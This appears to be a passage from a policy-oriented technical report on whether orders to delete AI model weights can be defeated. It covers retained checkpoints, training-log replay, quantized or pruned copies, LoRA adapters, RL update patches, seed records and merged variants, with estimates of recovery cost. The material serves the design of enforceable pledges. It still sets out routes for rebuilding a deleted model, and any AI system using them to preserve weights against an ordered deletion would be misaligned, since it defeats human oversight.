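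If an order required Ant Group to delete such a base model but not the checkpoints that were averaged to make it, the company could rebuild the model by averaging them again. Averaging 32 checkpoints of a trillion parameters each takes about 3 × 10^13 operations, less than a second of arithmetic on one chip, although reading the 64 TB of files would take much longer. None of the 32 files would match the deleted model's hash, and each alone would score somewhat lower than the deleted model. Ant Group would not need any optimizer state, so an order that also covered full training states could still miss these weights-only files.

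### Replaying a run from its logs

Finishing training from a checkpoint, or averaging several checkpoints, gives a model about as good as the original but with different weights. The exact weights can also be recovered in principle, because training with the same starting weights, data order, random numbers, software and hardware behaviour must give the same result.

*Unlearning at Scale*, first posted in August 2025 and since revised, tests this on real models. For each small batch, the training program logs the order of the examples, the random seed, the learning rate and the update the batch belongs to, along with checksums to detect corruption. A second run then starts from an earlier checkpoint and follows the log. The experiment succeeds only if every weight and the whole optimizer state match bit for bit.

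They matched for all three models in the experiments: Pythia 160M, Llama 3.2 1B and Pythia 2.8B, which have 0.16, 1.5 and 2.8 billion stored values respectively. The log for the largest model was 4.1 MB, 0.037% of the size of the starting checkpoint. If the log grew in proportion to the number of text sequences, the trillion-parameter run would need a log of about 0.4 TB, assuming sequences of 8,192 tokens.

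A file this small can't contain the model. It identifies the training examples but doesn't include their text, so replay also needs the data and a checkpoint. Replay doesn't save computation either. Replaying the Pythia 2.8B run took 3,192 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original. A company that kept its logs, code and data but no checkpoint would have to repeat the whole run from its random starting weights.

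The experiments were also far simpler than a frontier run. Each continued training an existing model on a single chip for less than an hour. With many chips, the order in which a program adds numbers can vary, and computers round after each addition, so the total can vary too. For example, if a machine keeps three digits and adds 0.004 to 1.00 twice, it rounds back to 1.00 each time, but if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.01. Over a long run, such differences would lead to different weights. *Unlearning at Scale* doesn't demonstrate exact replay on several chips, and its method works only if the developer set up the logging before training.

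A replay of Trinity Large's training would also have to reproduce the effects of intermittent chip failures and several changes its developers made during the run. They increased the batch size after 4.9 trillion tokens, upgraded their software late in the run and changed how they fed documents to the model before the last phase. A developer could in theory record all of this, but someone who only wants the capability back would have little need for a replay, because an ordinary run from the same checkpoint would probably do about as well.

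Logs and configuration files are more useful for avoiding failed training runs. Trinity Large's early runs broke down when the model began sending too many tokens to a few of its sub-networks, and the team fixed this with six simultaneous changes. A company that knew those settings could avoid the same failures, but much of this knowledge is in published reports and engineers' memories, which a deletion pledge can't erase.

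Replay can also help a company comply with an order, and *Unlearning at Scale* develops it for that purpose. If a court objects to some of the training data, the company can return to a checkpoint from before the model saw that data and replay the rest of the run without it. In one test on Pythia 160M, the unwanted examples came late enough that only 41% of the run needed repeating. But if m examples are scattered at random, the expected share is about m/(m + 1), or half the run for one example and 95% for 20. An order to delete every checkpoint, including those from before the model saw the data, would rule out this remedy. A government worried about what the model can do would still want those earlier checkpoints deleted.

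### The artifacts in order of recovery cost

The table ranks what a holder might keep from the trillion-parameter run by the computation it would still need to recover the base model.

| What the holder kept | Operations left | Share of original | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master weights or the full final training state | Almost none | About 0% | Follows from how training works |
| All 32 checkpoints whose average was the final model | 3 × 10^13 | About 0% | Estimated; Ling 2.0's developers made their model this way |
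| Ten constant-rate checkpoints from near the end | 1 × 10^13 | About 0%, for a similar but not identical model | Operations estimated; quality measured on smaller models |
| Snapshot just before a short decay | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4% | Estimated from the length of Tian and colleagues' decay |
| Snapshot at 90% of the tokens | 4.5 × 10^23 | 10% | Estimated |
| Snapshot just before a long decay | 9 × 10^23 | 20% | Estimated from Nemotron 3 Super's schedule |
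| Snapshot at 50% of the tokens | 2.25 × 10^24 | 50% | Estimated |
| Logs, code and data, without a checkpoint | 4.5 × 10^24 | 100% | Operations estimated; replay time measured on small models |
| Running averages alone | About 4.5 × 10^24 | About 100% | Estimated; no direct test |

The benchmark scores and replay times were measured, but all the operation counts are calculations for a hypothetical model. The row for ten constant-rate checkpoints is the least certain, because the direct comparisons between averaging and decay used models of 13 to 30 billion parameters, and averaging might do better or worse at a trillion.

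Destroying the training data along with the finished model would change the lower rows most. A company with only logs or an early snapshot would have to find trillions of suitable tokens before it could start training. The first three rows would stay the same, because rounding or averaging existing files requires no data.

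## Does a quantized or pruned copy count as the model?

Suppose a court orders a company to delete a model, and the company keeps a much smaller file made from it, either a quantized copy with fewer bits per weight or a pruned copy with some weights removed. For copies at 8 and 4 bits, measurements mostly contradict the argument that the file is no longer the model because most of the original information is gone. For smaller files, a lot depends on how they were made.

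### Rounding a group of weights

Quantization software divides the weights into small groups, each with its own scale. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, describe the simplest method. At 4 bits, every weight has to become one of 16 integers, from 0 to 15. If min and max are the smallest and largest weights in the group, then

scale = (max − min) / 15

stored integer = (weight − min) / scale, rounded to the nearest integer.

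To run the model, software multiplies each integer by the scale and adds min again. In a group of four weights that runs from −0.30 to 0.45, the scale is 0.05:

| Original weight | Before rounding | Stored integer | Converted back | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| −0.11 | 3.8 | 4 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.04 | 6.8 | 7 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.45 | 15 | 15 | 0.45 | 0 |

Any weight between −0.125 and −0.075 would also have become 4, so nobody can tell from the file that the original was −0.11. The error is never more than half the scale, or 0.025 here. Two bits would allow only four values, 0.25 apart, and both −0.11 and 0.04 would become −0.05.

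Real groups often have 128 weights. If the file stores each group's scale and min at 16 bits each, they add a quarter of a bit per weight, or about 0.03 TB on top of the trillion-parameter model's 0.5 TB. Actual files can be a little larger. ubergarm's *Kimi K2 Thinking GGUF* offers for download a 4-bit version of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking that takes about 0.58 TB. It averages 4.55 bits per weight, presumably because some parts stay at higher precision.

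Simply rounding each weight to 4 bits often works poorly. GPTQ, a widely used alternative, runs sample text through the model and adjusts the weights to offset one another's rounding errors. It needs little text. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) used 256 samples of at most 1,024 tokens each.

### What copies at 8 and 4 bits lose

Kurtić and colleagues ran over 500,000 evaluations on Meta's Llama 3.1 models, and *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) still calls their study the most comprehensive of its kind. These are the average scores on the harder of their two collections of general tests:

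| Llama 3.1 model | 16-bit original | 8-bit floating point | 8-bit integer | 4-bit integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 27.6 | 27.9 | 28.0 | 26.5 |
| 70 billion | 41.7 | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.6 |
| 405 billion | 48.7 | 48.7 | 47.9 | 48.2 |

On the easier collection, the 405-billion-parameter model scored 86.79 before quantization and 86.78 at 4 bits. The 8-bit versions sometimes do no better than the 4-bit ones because they also round the intermediate results the model computes, while the 4-bit versions round only the weights. The 4-bit copy of the 70-billion-parameter model also scored far higher than the unquantized 8-billion-parameter model, so a holder who kept a slightly degraded copy of a strong model would still have a strong model.

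A 4-bit copy also needs less hardware to run. The largest Llama model ran acceptably on four chips at 4 bits but needed 16 chips at 16 bits. Under a non-transfer pledge, leaking the 4-bit copy may therefore be worse than leaking the 16-bit one, because the 4-bit copy takes a quarter of the time to send and is easier for the recipient to run.

The copies do not produce identical text. Kurtić and colleagues gave the original and quantized versions of the two larger models the same prompts, with random sampling turned off. The two versions' answers scored 0.7 out of 1 for overlap in individual words and 0.96 for similarity of meaning.

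Small errors might matter more for reasoning models, which write out thousands of tokens of working before they answer. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested reasoning models from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that the best 4-bit methods usually lowered scores by about 1% or less. Kurtić and colleagues got similar results for most of the reasoning models they tried, but the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept only 93.5% of its score at 4 bits. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a significant drop at 4 bits on all three of its skill tests, and therefore uses only 8-bit models in the rest of its experiments. Its models were also small, and small models seem to tolerate rounding less well.

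### Long inputs and long tasks

Quantizing to 4 bits does the clearest damage when a model has to find facts in very long documents. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from the Llama family and Alibaba's Qwen family, mostly on inputs of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. The 8-bit methods reduced performance by at most 0.8% on average. The three 4-bit methods reduced it by 1.8%, 2.7% and 6.9%, with larger losses on longer inputs and in languages other than English.

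The averages hide some severe failures. The worst of the three methods lowered the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score on a multilingual search task by 59%. That method is the default 4-bit option in some popular software, so a company could easily end up with a copy made that way. Yet it raised the score of a Qwen model of nearly the same size by 0.6% on the same task. Kurtić and colleagues had found that Llama models kept at least 98% of their long-input scores at 4 bits, but they used a carefully tuned version of GPTQ, and their averages included inputs as short as 4,000 tokens.

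Results for agents, models that use software tools over many steps, are also mixed. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites an evaluation by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit quantization reduced performance by 1–3% on tool use but 10–15% on realistic applications. Mehboob and colleagues compared four coding agents with their 4-bit versions and found no statistically significant loss of accuracy. However, even the best original solved only 14% of the problems, compared with about 11% for its 4-bit versions, and small losses are hard to detect when scores are this low.

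In their most striking result, quantization changed how the agent worked. Across three runs, the original 7-billion-parameter agent solved 17 problems without testing its code and 10 with testing. After one kind of 4-bit quantization, it solved none without testing and 25 with it. The total fell only from 27 to 25, so anyone who compared only final scores would have missed the change.

A holder who wants a good 4-bit copy can choose a quantization method that suits the model. Even a copy that performs poorly on a 300-page document might answer short questions about building a weapon as well as the original.

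### Below four bits

Ordinary quantization methods lose accuracy quickly below 4 bits. In *QUASAR* (2026), a model averaged 46.1 on five mathematics tests at full precision. Copies made with GPTQ averaged 44.1 at 4 bits, 36.5 at 3 bits and 0.6 at 2 bits, while copies made by plain rounding averaged 40.8, 4.4 and 0.2. The 2-bit GPTQ copy in this experiment was effectively not a working model.

Quantization tends to reduce a model's performance on hard tasks first. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), a small Qwen model's score on competition mathematics fell from 45.6% at 16 bits to 30% at 3 bits, while its score on primary-school arithmetic stayed at about 90%. An inspector who tested a 3-bit copy only on easy questions would therefore miss the loss, and testing it only on hard questions might lead the inspector to underrate the copy.

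Further training can recover much of the loss. QUASAR's own method, which trains the model while rounding its weights, raised the 2-bit score from 0.6 to 29.6. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) describes a related approach for 4-bit copies, which trains the copy to match the original's predictions. It returned several Nvidia models to nearly their 16-bit accuracy without the full training data. But this approach needs the original, so a company would have to apply the method before deleting the original.

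Very large models can sometimes keep most of their ability at 2 bits. *GSQ* (2026) reduced most of the expert weights of Kimi K2.5, another trillion-parameter model, from 4 bits to 2. Its scores stayed close to the original's on one mathematics test and rose on another and on a coding test, but fell on graduate-level science questions. *GSQ* attributes the fall partly to its sample text, which was mostly mathematics and code. Nvidia released a model with roughly 2-bit experts, so it evidently thought the model was still worth using, even though *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes the quantization as "very aggressive and lossy by design".

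The number of bits per weight doesn't alone determine how well a copy works. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) compared versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on software-engineering tasks that take an agent about 150 tool calls each. Earlier copies at or below 3 bits solved at most 72% as many tasks as the original, although one of them had scored within a point of it on competition mathematics. Kim's method chose the rounding to protect the text that the model itself writes during such tasks. The resulting copies solved 47 tasks at 3 bits, 46 at 2.5 bits and 33 at 2 bits, while the original solved 44.

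The 2.5-bit file is about 9 GB, compared with 55.6 GB for the original. Kim tested his own method on one model, with one attempt per software task, and took the results for the earlier copies from a different test setup. Even so, a rule written in early 2026 that exempted copies below 3 bits as too damaged to matter might have looked reasonable and then failed within the year.

### Models released at four bits

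For some recent models, the 4-bit file is what the developer tested, released and serves to users, rather than a reduced copy of a better original. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company did the later stages of training with most of the weights at 4.25 bits each. The larger model's 116.8 billion parameters take up only about 65 GB.

Moonshot AI did the same with Kimi K2 Thinking. According to *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, every benchmark result the company published for the model came from the 4-bit version. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 4-bit weights for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and according to Nvidia's page on the model, training used 4-bit weights from the first fine-tuning stage onward. Other models released with quantized weights include MiniMax-M3.1-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, both tested in *VR-SparseQuant* (2026).

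In this kind of training, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes it, the program rounds the experts' 32-bit master weights to 4 bits at each step, computes the model's predictions with the rounded values, and applies the updates to the master weights. The model adapts to the rounding as it trains. The master weights may survive in a training checkpoint, but users receive answers only from the 4-bit version.

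A "4-bit model" usually has some weights stored at higher precision. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) compares three releases and finds that all three quantize the expert weights, which take up most of the space. OpenAI and Moonshot AI left the attention layers, the router and the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back at higher precision, and DeepSeek stored most of its other weights at 8 bits. Nvidia has also used a 4-bit format for much of the computation in pretraining. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that when its developers switched to 16 bits at three points in the run and continued training for 74 billion tokens, the loss differed from the 4-bit run's by less than 0.4% on average.

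An order to delete a model's "full-precision weights" might therefore not cover the only version of Kimi K2 Thinking that anyone uses. Adding "and any lower-precision copy" would still leave gaps. Nvidia (2026) published a version of Kimi K3 in Nvidia's own 4-bit format, which encodes the weights differently at about the same precision. Anyone could also convert a 4-bit file back to 16 bits, which would make it about four times as large without restoring any information. A safer clause would cover the weights at any precision and in any format.

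The label "4-bit" also doesn't show whether a better version exists. Nvidia released *Nemotron 3 Super* as separate 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit files, plus a base model, so someone who deleted only the 4-bit file would have lost very little.

### Pruning and retraining

Pruning removes the parts of a model that contribute least. Width pruning makes each layer narrower, and depth pruning removes whole layers. The model usually gets worse at first, so developers train it further, often with the original as a teacher. (A model that learns only from another model's outputs, and inherits none of its weights, raises a separate question about derivatives.)

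Nvidia's Minitron project made this approach well known. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) describes how Nvidia cut a 15-billion-parameter model to 8 billion and 4 billion parameters. It reports that the resulting models were more accurate than models of the same sizes trained from scratch, and took much less compute to train. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) applies the method to other companies' models. Nvidia pruned Llama 3.1 8B to about 4 billion parameters and retrained it on 94 billion tokens, while the similar-sized models it was compared with were trained on 2 trillion to 15 trillion.

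Nvidia didn't have Meta's training data, so it first adapted the original model to its own data, using another 100 billion tokens. *UniComp* (2026) estimates that the whole process took 2.3 to 7.5 days on about 256 chips. By the rule of thumb used for the trillion-parameter model, the process needed roughly 9 × 10^21 operations, including those used to run the teacher model. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10^23 operations, so pruning and retraining took a little over 1% of the original computation.

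More recent work shows how much the inherited weights help. *Small LLMs* (2026) cut Llama 3.1 8B in half and retrained it on only 10 billion tokens. The result scored 19.5 points higher on average than a model of the same size trained from scratch on as many tokens, which averaged 46.8. Tripling the data for the model trained from scratch raised its average only to 55.5.

These results measure a pruned model's advantage over training from scratch, not how much of the original's ability it recovered. A pruned model can beat every other model of its size and still be clearly weaker than the one it came from. Both experiments started from an 8-billion-parameter model, so the figure of about 1% may not apply to a model with a trillion parameters. Still, the experiments show that a pruned file can save its holder most of the cost of training a useful model, which is a good reason to treat it as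 a covered artifact.

### Files with missing parts

*A 35B Hybrid-Attention Mixture-of-Experts Model on a 6GB 2011 GPU* (2026) describes a model whose accuracy on the tasks tested did not change after half its experts were removed, leaving 128 of 256 in each layer. Together with 4-bit quantization, this reduced a model that would take about 70 GB at 16 bits to 10.5 GB.

But the pruning method ranked the experts by how strongly the router favoured them and how much they contributed to the output, then dropped the lowest-ranked half. That ranking requires running the complete model. A file that had lost half its experts through a disk failure or arbitrary deletion would be missing some of the most useful ones and could perform much worse. The tests also covered only some of the model's abilities, and an expert that rarely matters on common tasks might matter a lot on an unusual one.

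The evidence on missing layers is weaker still. Nvidia's depth-pruned Minitron models lost layers and recovered much of their performance through retraining, though *UniComp* notes that the width-pruned versions reached lower losses on the same amount of data. Again, the engineers chose which layers to remove and had the original model to train against, so their results don't show how well a holder could repair a file missing an arbitrary set of layers, or what the repair would cost.

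The share of weights in a file is a poor guide to its value. In gpt-oss-120b, the attention layers, which let the model relate one token to another, make up 0.8% of the parameters. A file without them would contain over 99% of the weights but would probably produce nothing useful until someone trained replacements. Removing half the experts would cut about 49% of the weights, yet the model might work almost as well as before if someone chose carefully which experts to remove. The attention weights would fit in about 2 GB at 16 bits, so someone who had the file without them could restore the whole model by obtaining just those weights.

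## Do fine-tuned variants, adapters and patches carry the original model?

Fine-tuning adds information to a model, whereas quantizing or pruning removes it. Developers can store the addition with the original weights or in a separate file. A company that has to delete a model may therefore hold complete variants that contain it, as well as much smaller files that record only the changes. How useful those smaller files are depends mainly on whether the holder has, or can get, the model they were made for.

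### The arithmetic of an adapter

A language model's weights are arranged in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Full fine-tuning can change every number in every matrix. LoRA leaves the original matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W:

W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is called the rank, and developers keep it small. With a rank of 1, suppose B is the column (1, 2, 0) and A is the row (3, 0, 1). Then BA is

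| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Six stored numbers describe a change to nine weights, but only a change in which every row is a multiple of A.

The saving grows with the size of the matrix. A matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 has 67.1 million weights. At rank 16, B and A together have 262,144 numbers, or 0.39% as many. At 2 bytes per number, the matrix takes 134 MB and its adapter about half a megabyte. If all the weights of the trillion-parameter example were in matrices of this size, an adapter for the whole model would take about 7.8 GB, compared with 2 TB for the model. Many adapters are smaller because they change only some of the matrices.

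Software usually multiplies BA by a scaling factor before adding it to W. According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), B normally starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model. The same paper notes that LoRA often performs worse than full fine-tuning, although earlier work found that LoRA makes a model forget less of what it had already learned.

### What the holder has in each case

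A developer can add an adapter's update, BA, to the original weight matrix, W, and save only the result. This merged variant runs as fast as the original and takes up the same space. Most of its numbers may differ slightly from the original's, so its hash is different, but it contains nearly all of the original. For example, a rank-16 adapter can change an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix along only 16 of its 8,192 independent directions.

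Full fine-tuning has no such limit, but it also seems to leave most of the original in place. A weight matrix can be broken down into a set of directions, each with a strength. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) compared these directions before and after fine-tuning in language and vision models and found that the strongest ones barely turned. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) found that fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on commonsense questions increased the few largest strengths and hardly changed the rest.

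Similar weights do not guarantee similar abilities. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) examined 14 combinations of model and fine-tuning task, and in 13 of them the fine-tuned model's score collapsed on at least one benchmark. A company that kept only a variant might therefore have a model that is bad at something the original did well. The paper's repair method removes part of the change fine-tuning made to the weights, which requires both the variant and its base. A company that had deleted the base would have to restore the lost ability through ordinary training. That still takes far fewer resources than training a new model from scratch, so the risk of such damage is a poor reason to leave variants out of a pledge.

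An adapter without its base does not carry the original model, because the 7.8 GB file contains none of W. Adding it to some other model's matrices would at best do nothing useful, and often the shapes would not match. A holder who wanted the model back would have to repeat essentially all of the original training and would save only the fine-tuning. There may be other reasons to delete the adapter, for instance if its developer trained it on personal data that the order was meant to protect.

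An adapter is much more useful to someone who already has the base model. A company that fine-tuned the public Kimi-K2-Base with LoRA and promised never to transfer the resulting variant would break the spirit of that promise by sending a partner the adapter. The partner could download the base and add the adapter to it. For a trillion parameters at rank 16, this takes little computation, about as much as averaging 32 checkpoints.

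The recovery cost of an adapter can be close to 100% for a holder who lacks the base model and close to zero for one who has it. It can fall after the pledge is signed if the developer publishes the base model or a thief leaks it. A pledge that classed adapters as harmless because nobody outside the company had the base model would need to provide for that possibility.

### Recovering the base from several variants

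A company that deletes a base model but keeps a collection of merged variants still has useful models, and it can sometimes recover the base model's exact weights from them. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) demonstrated this for variants made with LoRA in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*. Each variant is the sum of the same original matrix and a different low-rank change, so someone with enough variants can work out the original matrix.

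The researchers tested the method on an image classifier, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the language model Mistral 7B. They used five variants of each of the first two models. For Mistral, they used 12 variants with ordinary fine-tuning and, in a separate test, eight that had also been through preference training, which developers use to make a model's answers safer and more helpful. The Stable Diffusion variants came from civitai, a public website where users share models, so the method worked on files the researchers had not made themselves.

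When the original Stable Diffusion model and the recovered one were given the same prompts, their images scored 0.009 on a measure of visual difference, where 0 means no difference. The individual variants averaged 0.514. The recovery required no training data and did not involve running the models. For Mistral 7B, it took under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics chips, a negligible share of the cost of training.

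The method needs several variants of exactly the same base model. Horwitz and colleagues did not show that it works for full fine-tuning, which they called probably the hardest case, and the largest model they tested had 7 billion parameters. They knew of no developer that had released several versions of a foundation model aligned with LoRA, so the danger they described for major releases was still hypothetical in early 2024. But they expected later methods to need fewer variants, and they knew of no defence.

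Exact recovery matters most when the base is more sensitive than its variants, for example because the developer added safety training only to the variants. If an order required a company to delete such a base but let it keep a dozen LoRA variants for existing customers, the company would still have enough material to reconstruct the base. If the order was about a dangerous capability that the variants shared, the exemption would defeat it even without reconstruction.

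### Patches from reinforcement learning

During reinforcement learning, developers often use one set of machines to write answers to the practice tasks and another to train the model on those answers, sometimes in different regions. The machines that write answers need new weights after every update, and sending the whole model each time is slow. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that moving a full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model between two AWS regions takes 87.5 minutes.

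Several systems described in 2026 instead send a patch containing only the values that changed. Patches are small because the machines that generate answers typically use the bfloat16 working weights, and most updates to the master weights are too small to change the working weights. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained with a learning rate of 0.000003, which is roughly how far Adam moves a weight in one step. Near 0.6, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.004 apart, so a weight that started exactly on one would have to move 0.002 to round to the next. That would take about 650 steps in the same direction. A weight near 0.02 would need about 20 such steps.

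*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that each step changed more than 99.4% of the 32-bit weights but only 0.6–0.7% of their bfloat16 copies in the same training runs.

The three systems differ mostly in scale and in how they write down a change:

| System | Weights changed per step | Models tested | Contents of a patch | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE, by Miahi and Belilovsky | About 1% | 0.5 to 7 billion parameters | Positions and new values | 79 times smaller by default, about 130 times in live runs |
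| SparseRL-Sync, by Hu and colleagues | 0.6–0.7% in a 30-billion-parameter model | 8 to 671 billion | Positions and new values | 60 to 101 times smaller |
| NeMo-DCR, by Jiang and colleagues | 0.6–1.2% in six models | Up to 1 trillion | Mostly which bits flipped, otherwise new values | 12 to 40 times faster, in stress tests with 3% or 5% of weights changed |

All three rebuild the new bfloat16 weights bit for bit. Storing the new value or the flipped bits avoids the rounding error that can arise from subtracting the old value from the new one and adding the difference back later.

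Other measurements are a little higher. Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *AuroraRL* that one step changed 1.12% of the weights in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 2.56% in Llama 3 8B. They also reported a 79-fold reduction for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

At PULSE's 79-fold reduction, one update of the trillion-parameter example would be about 25 GB and take 20 seconds to send over a 10-gigabit link. This estimate is rough because the 79-fold figure comes from much smaller models and compression varies between systems. In *AReaL-DTE* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the patches for a 30-billion-parameter model were on average only 16 times smaller than the full checkpoint. At that ratio, the example's patch would be about 120 GB. Patches may become smaller as developers move to coarser number formats. Hu and colleagues found that only 0.07% of the weights changed per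 step when they rounded to 8 bits.

As Jiang and colleagues point out, a patch fits only the version of the model it was computed from. A 25 GB patch contains about 1% of the model's weights, scattered across all its layers, and nobody could run it without that version. But a holder who had deleted the final weights could rebuild them exactly, with no training or data, by taking an old checkpoint and applying every later patch in order. This would recover the 16-bit weights used for serving, which are enough to run the model, but not the master weights or the optimizer state.

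PULSE's developers measured sparsity over runs of 400 steps, and 400 patches of 25 GB each would total 10 TB, five times the size of the example model. An order that applied only to files above, say, 100 GB would still miss every patch. Deleting a few patches from the middle of the sequence might not do much to stop the holder from rebuilding the model either. If the patches store new values, a missing one would leave at most about 1% of the weights slightly out of date, and later patches would correct some of those. The holder would probably still have a working copy, though not an exact one.

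A patch that records which bits flipped can also be used to undo the change, because flipping them again restores the old values. Someone with the final model and a full set of such patches could recover most of the model as it was before reinforcement learning. With NeMo-DCR the result would be incomplete, because the system stores some changes as new values without recording the old ones. AReaL-DTE instead calculates the previous version of the weights from the current master weights and the optimizer state, so it doesn't have to keep a copy. Peng and colleagues don't claim that this recovers the earlier master weights bit for bit. Still, ordering a company to delete the version from one step earlier would achieve very little if the company could keep its latest full training state.

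Patches may exist only as network traffic, or they may be saved as files that remain until someone removes them. AuroraRL saves each step as a numbered file that never changes afterwards, and AReaL-DTE can pass its patches through shared storage. Hu and colleagues list Composer 2, a commercial model from the coding company Cursor, among the systems that already send sparse updates like these. Ruan and colleagues describe it as a 1.04-trillion-parameter model trained across three GPU regions. To delete such a model, a developer would have to look for patches in all three regions, as well as for the complete copies on the machines that received the patches.

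Reinforcement learning may leave most of the starting model's weights nearly unchanged, even by the end of a run. Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier research in which it changed only 5–30% of a model's parameters, based on a coarse comparison of checkpoints. If a pledge covered a base model but not the version its developer had trained further with reinforcement learning, the holder would still have most of the base model's weights almost as they were.

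### Fine-tuning stored as random seeds

The smallest known records of a fine-tuned model take up less space than a photograph. They work because computers generate "random" numbers from a starting number, called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023) introduced a method called MeZO that uses this. At each step, the program draws a random number z for every weight. It moves all the weights a tiny distance ε in the direction given by these numbers and measures the loss, then moves them the same distance the other way and measures the loss again. From the two losses it calculates a slope and updates each weight:

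slope = (first loss − second loss) / 2ε

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope × z

If ε is 0.001 and the losses are 2.302 and 2.298, the slope is 2. Repeating the update later requires only the seed, the slope and the settings, because the program can regenerate all the values of z.

In *MeZO*, Malladi and Gao (2023) report that a fine-tuned model with 66 billion parameters can be stored in less than 0.1 MB, compared with 38 MB for a LoRA adapter. The stored data consist of 20,000 slopes at 2 bytes each, or 40 KB. The fine-tuned model itself would take about 132 GB at 16 bits per parameter.

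A MeZO record is much easier to use than the replay logs in *Unlearning at Scale*. *ZOCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replays such records on an ordinary processor, without training data and without running the model. For the trillion-parameter example, replaying 20,000 steps, including generating the random numbers, would take well under a millionth of the operations used in the original training.

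Sun and colleagues also tested how exact the replay is. Before each update, MeZO moves the weights and then moves them back, but rounding leaves them slightly off from where they started. When the researchers skipped these movements and applied only the updates, the result drifted from the original, and more so over 800 steps than over 200. When they repeated every movement in order, the weights matched bit for bit. A holder who applied only the updates would end up with a different hash, though quite possibly with a model that performed about as well.

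Researchers have since extended the idea. *ZO-ASR* (2025) fine-tunes a speech-recognition model with 1.55 billion parameters and stores the result as 50,000 seeds and slopes in less than 1 MB. The same record can be used to reverse the fine-tuning, so a company that kept a variant and its record would also have kept the original model, at least up to rounding. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) describes a related method that creates many randomly altered versions of a model, scores each one, and shifts the weights towards the alterations that scored well. *DART-ES* (2026) uses this method and keeps only a seed and a score for each altered version.

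The main drawback of methods like MeZO is speed. *FZOO* (Dang, Guo and colleagues) reports that they usually need tens of times more steps than ordinary fine-tuning. Its own method runs the model about a third as many times as MeZO does, in tests that included models of up to 66 billion parameters. Malladi and Gao add that MeZO relies on a pretrained base and is unlikely to work for training a model from scratch. A seed record can therefore be used to rebuild a variant, but probably not a base model.

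These methods still seem to be mostly a research topic, and a developer that used them would probably have larger files to delete as well. For example, the system built by Sun and colleagues keeps two full copies of the model in ordinary memory and regularly saves one to disk. But file size can't determine what a pledge covers, because a 40-kilobyte seed record can be enough for anyone who has the base model to recover the complete fine-tuned model.

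### Customers' variants and merged models

Many variants belong to people who had no part in whatever led to the deletion. Some customers fine-tune a model through a cloud service and never receive a file, as with the private custom models on AWS's Bedrock. Others download an open model, fine-tune it on their own machines and may share the result. Horwitz and colleagues note that many LoRA variants, often of the same base model, are publicly available on Hugging Face and civitai.

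Suppose 1,000 customers have each fine-tuned the trillion-parameter model. If the provider stored their work as 7.8 GB adapters, it would have 7.8 TB of adapters and one 2 TB base. An order to delete the base but spare the adapters would remove the model but leave every customer with an adapter that no longer worked. If the provider had stored merged variants instead, sparing them would keep the customers' work usable but leave 1,000 nearly complete copies of the model, about 2,000 TB in all.

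A customer who lost a variant would have to start again with another model. The old adapter wouldn't help, because it was trained to adjust one particular set of weights. Computation might be the smallest part of the burden. Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens would take about 3 × 10^18 operations by the usual rule of thumb, less than a millionth of what the original training took. But a hospital that used its variant to sort referral letters would also have to test the replacement, perhaps get it approved again, and accept that it might make different mistakes. If the hospital had deleted its training examples for privacy reasons, it might not be able to repeat the fine-tuning at all.

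Users also combine variants of the same base by averaging their weights. If one variant is W + C and another is W + D, the average is

W + (C + D)/2

The average still contains the base model W in full, however many variants go into it, but averaging doesn't recover W exactly. In the Stable Diffusion experiment, the average of five variants scored 0.482 for image difference, hardly better than the 0.514 of a single variant.

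An order aimed at one variant is harder to apply to such a mixture. If a company had built W lawfully and then fine-tuned it on stolen data to get W + C, the mixture would contain only half of C. Whether that half still holds anything taken from the stolen data depends on the particular model and can't be determined from the formula. Whoever made the mixture may not know that C is in it, because the models they combined may have been mixtures too. Tests of common origin could show that two files are related, but the owner would first need a reason to run one.

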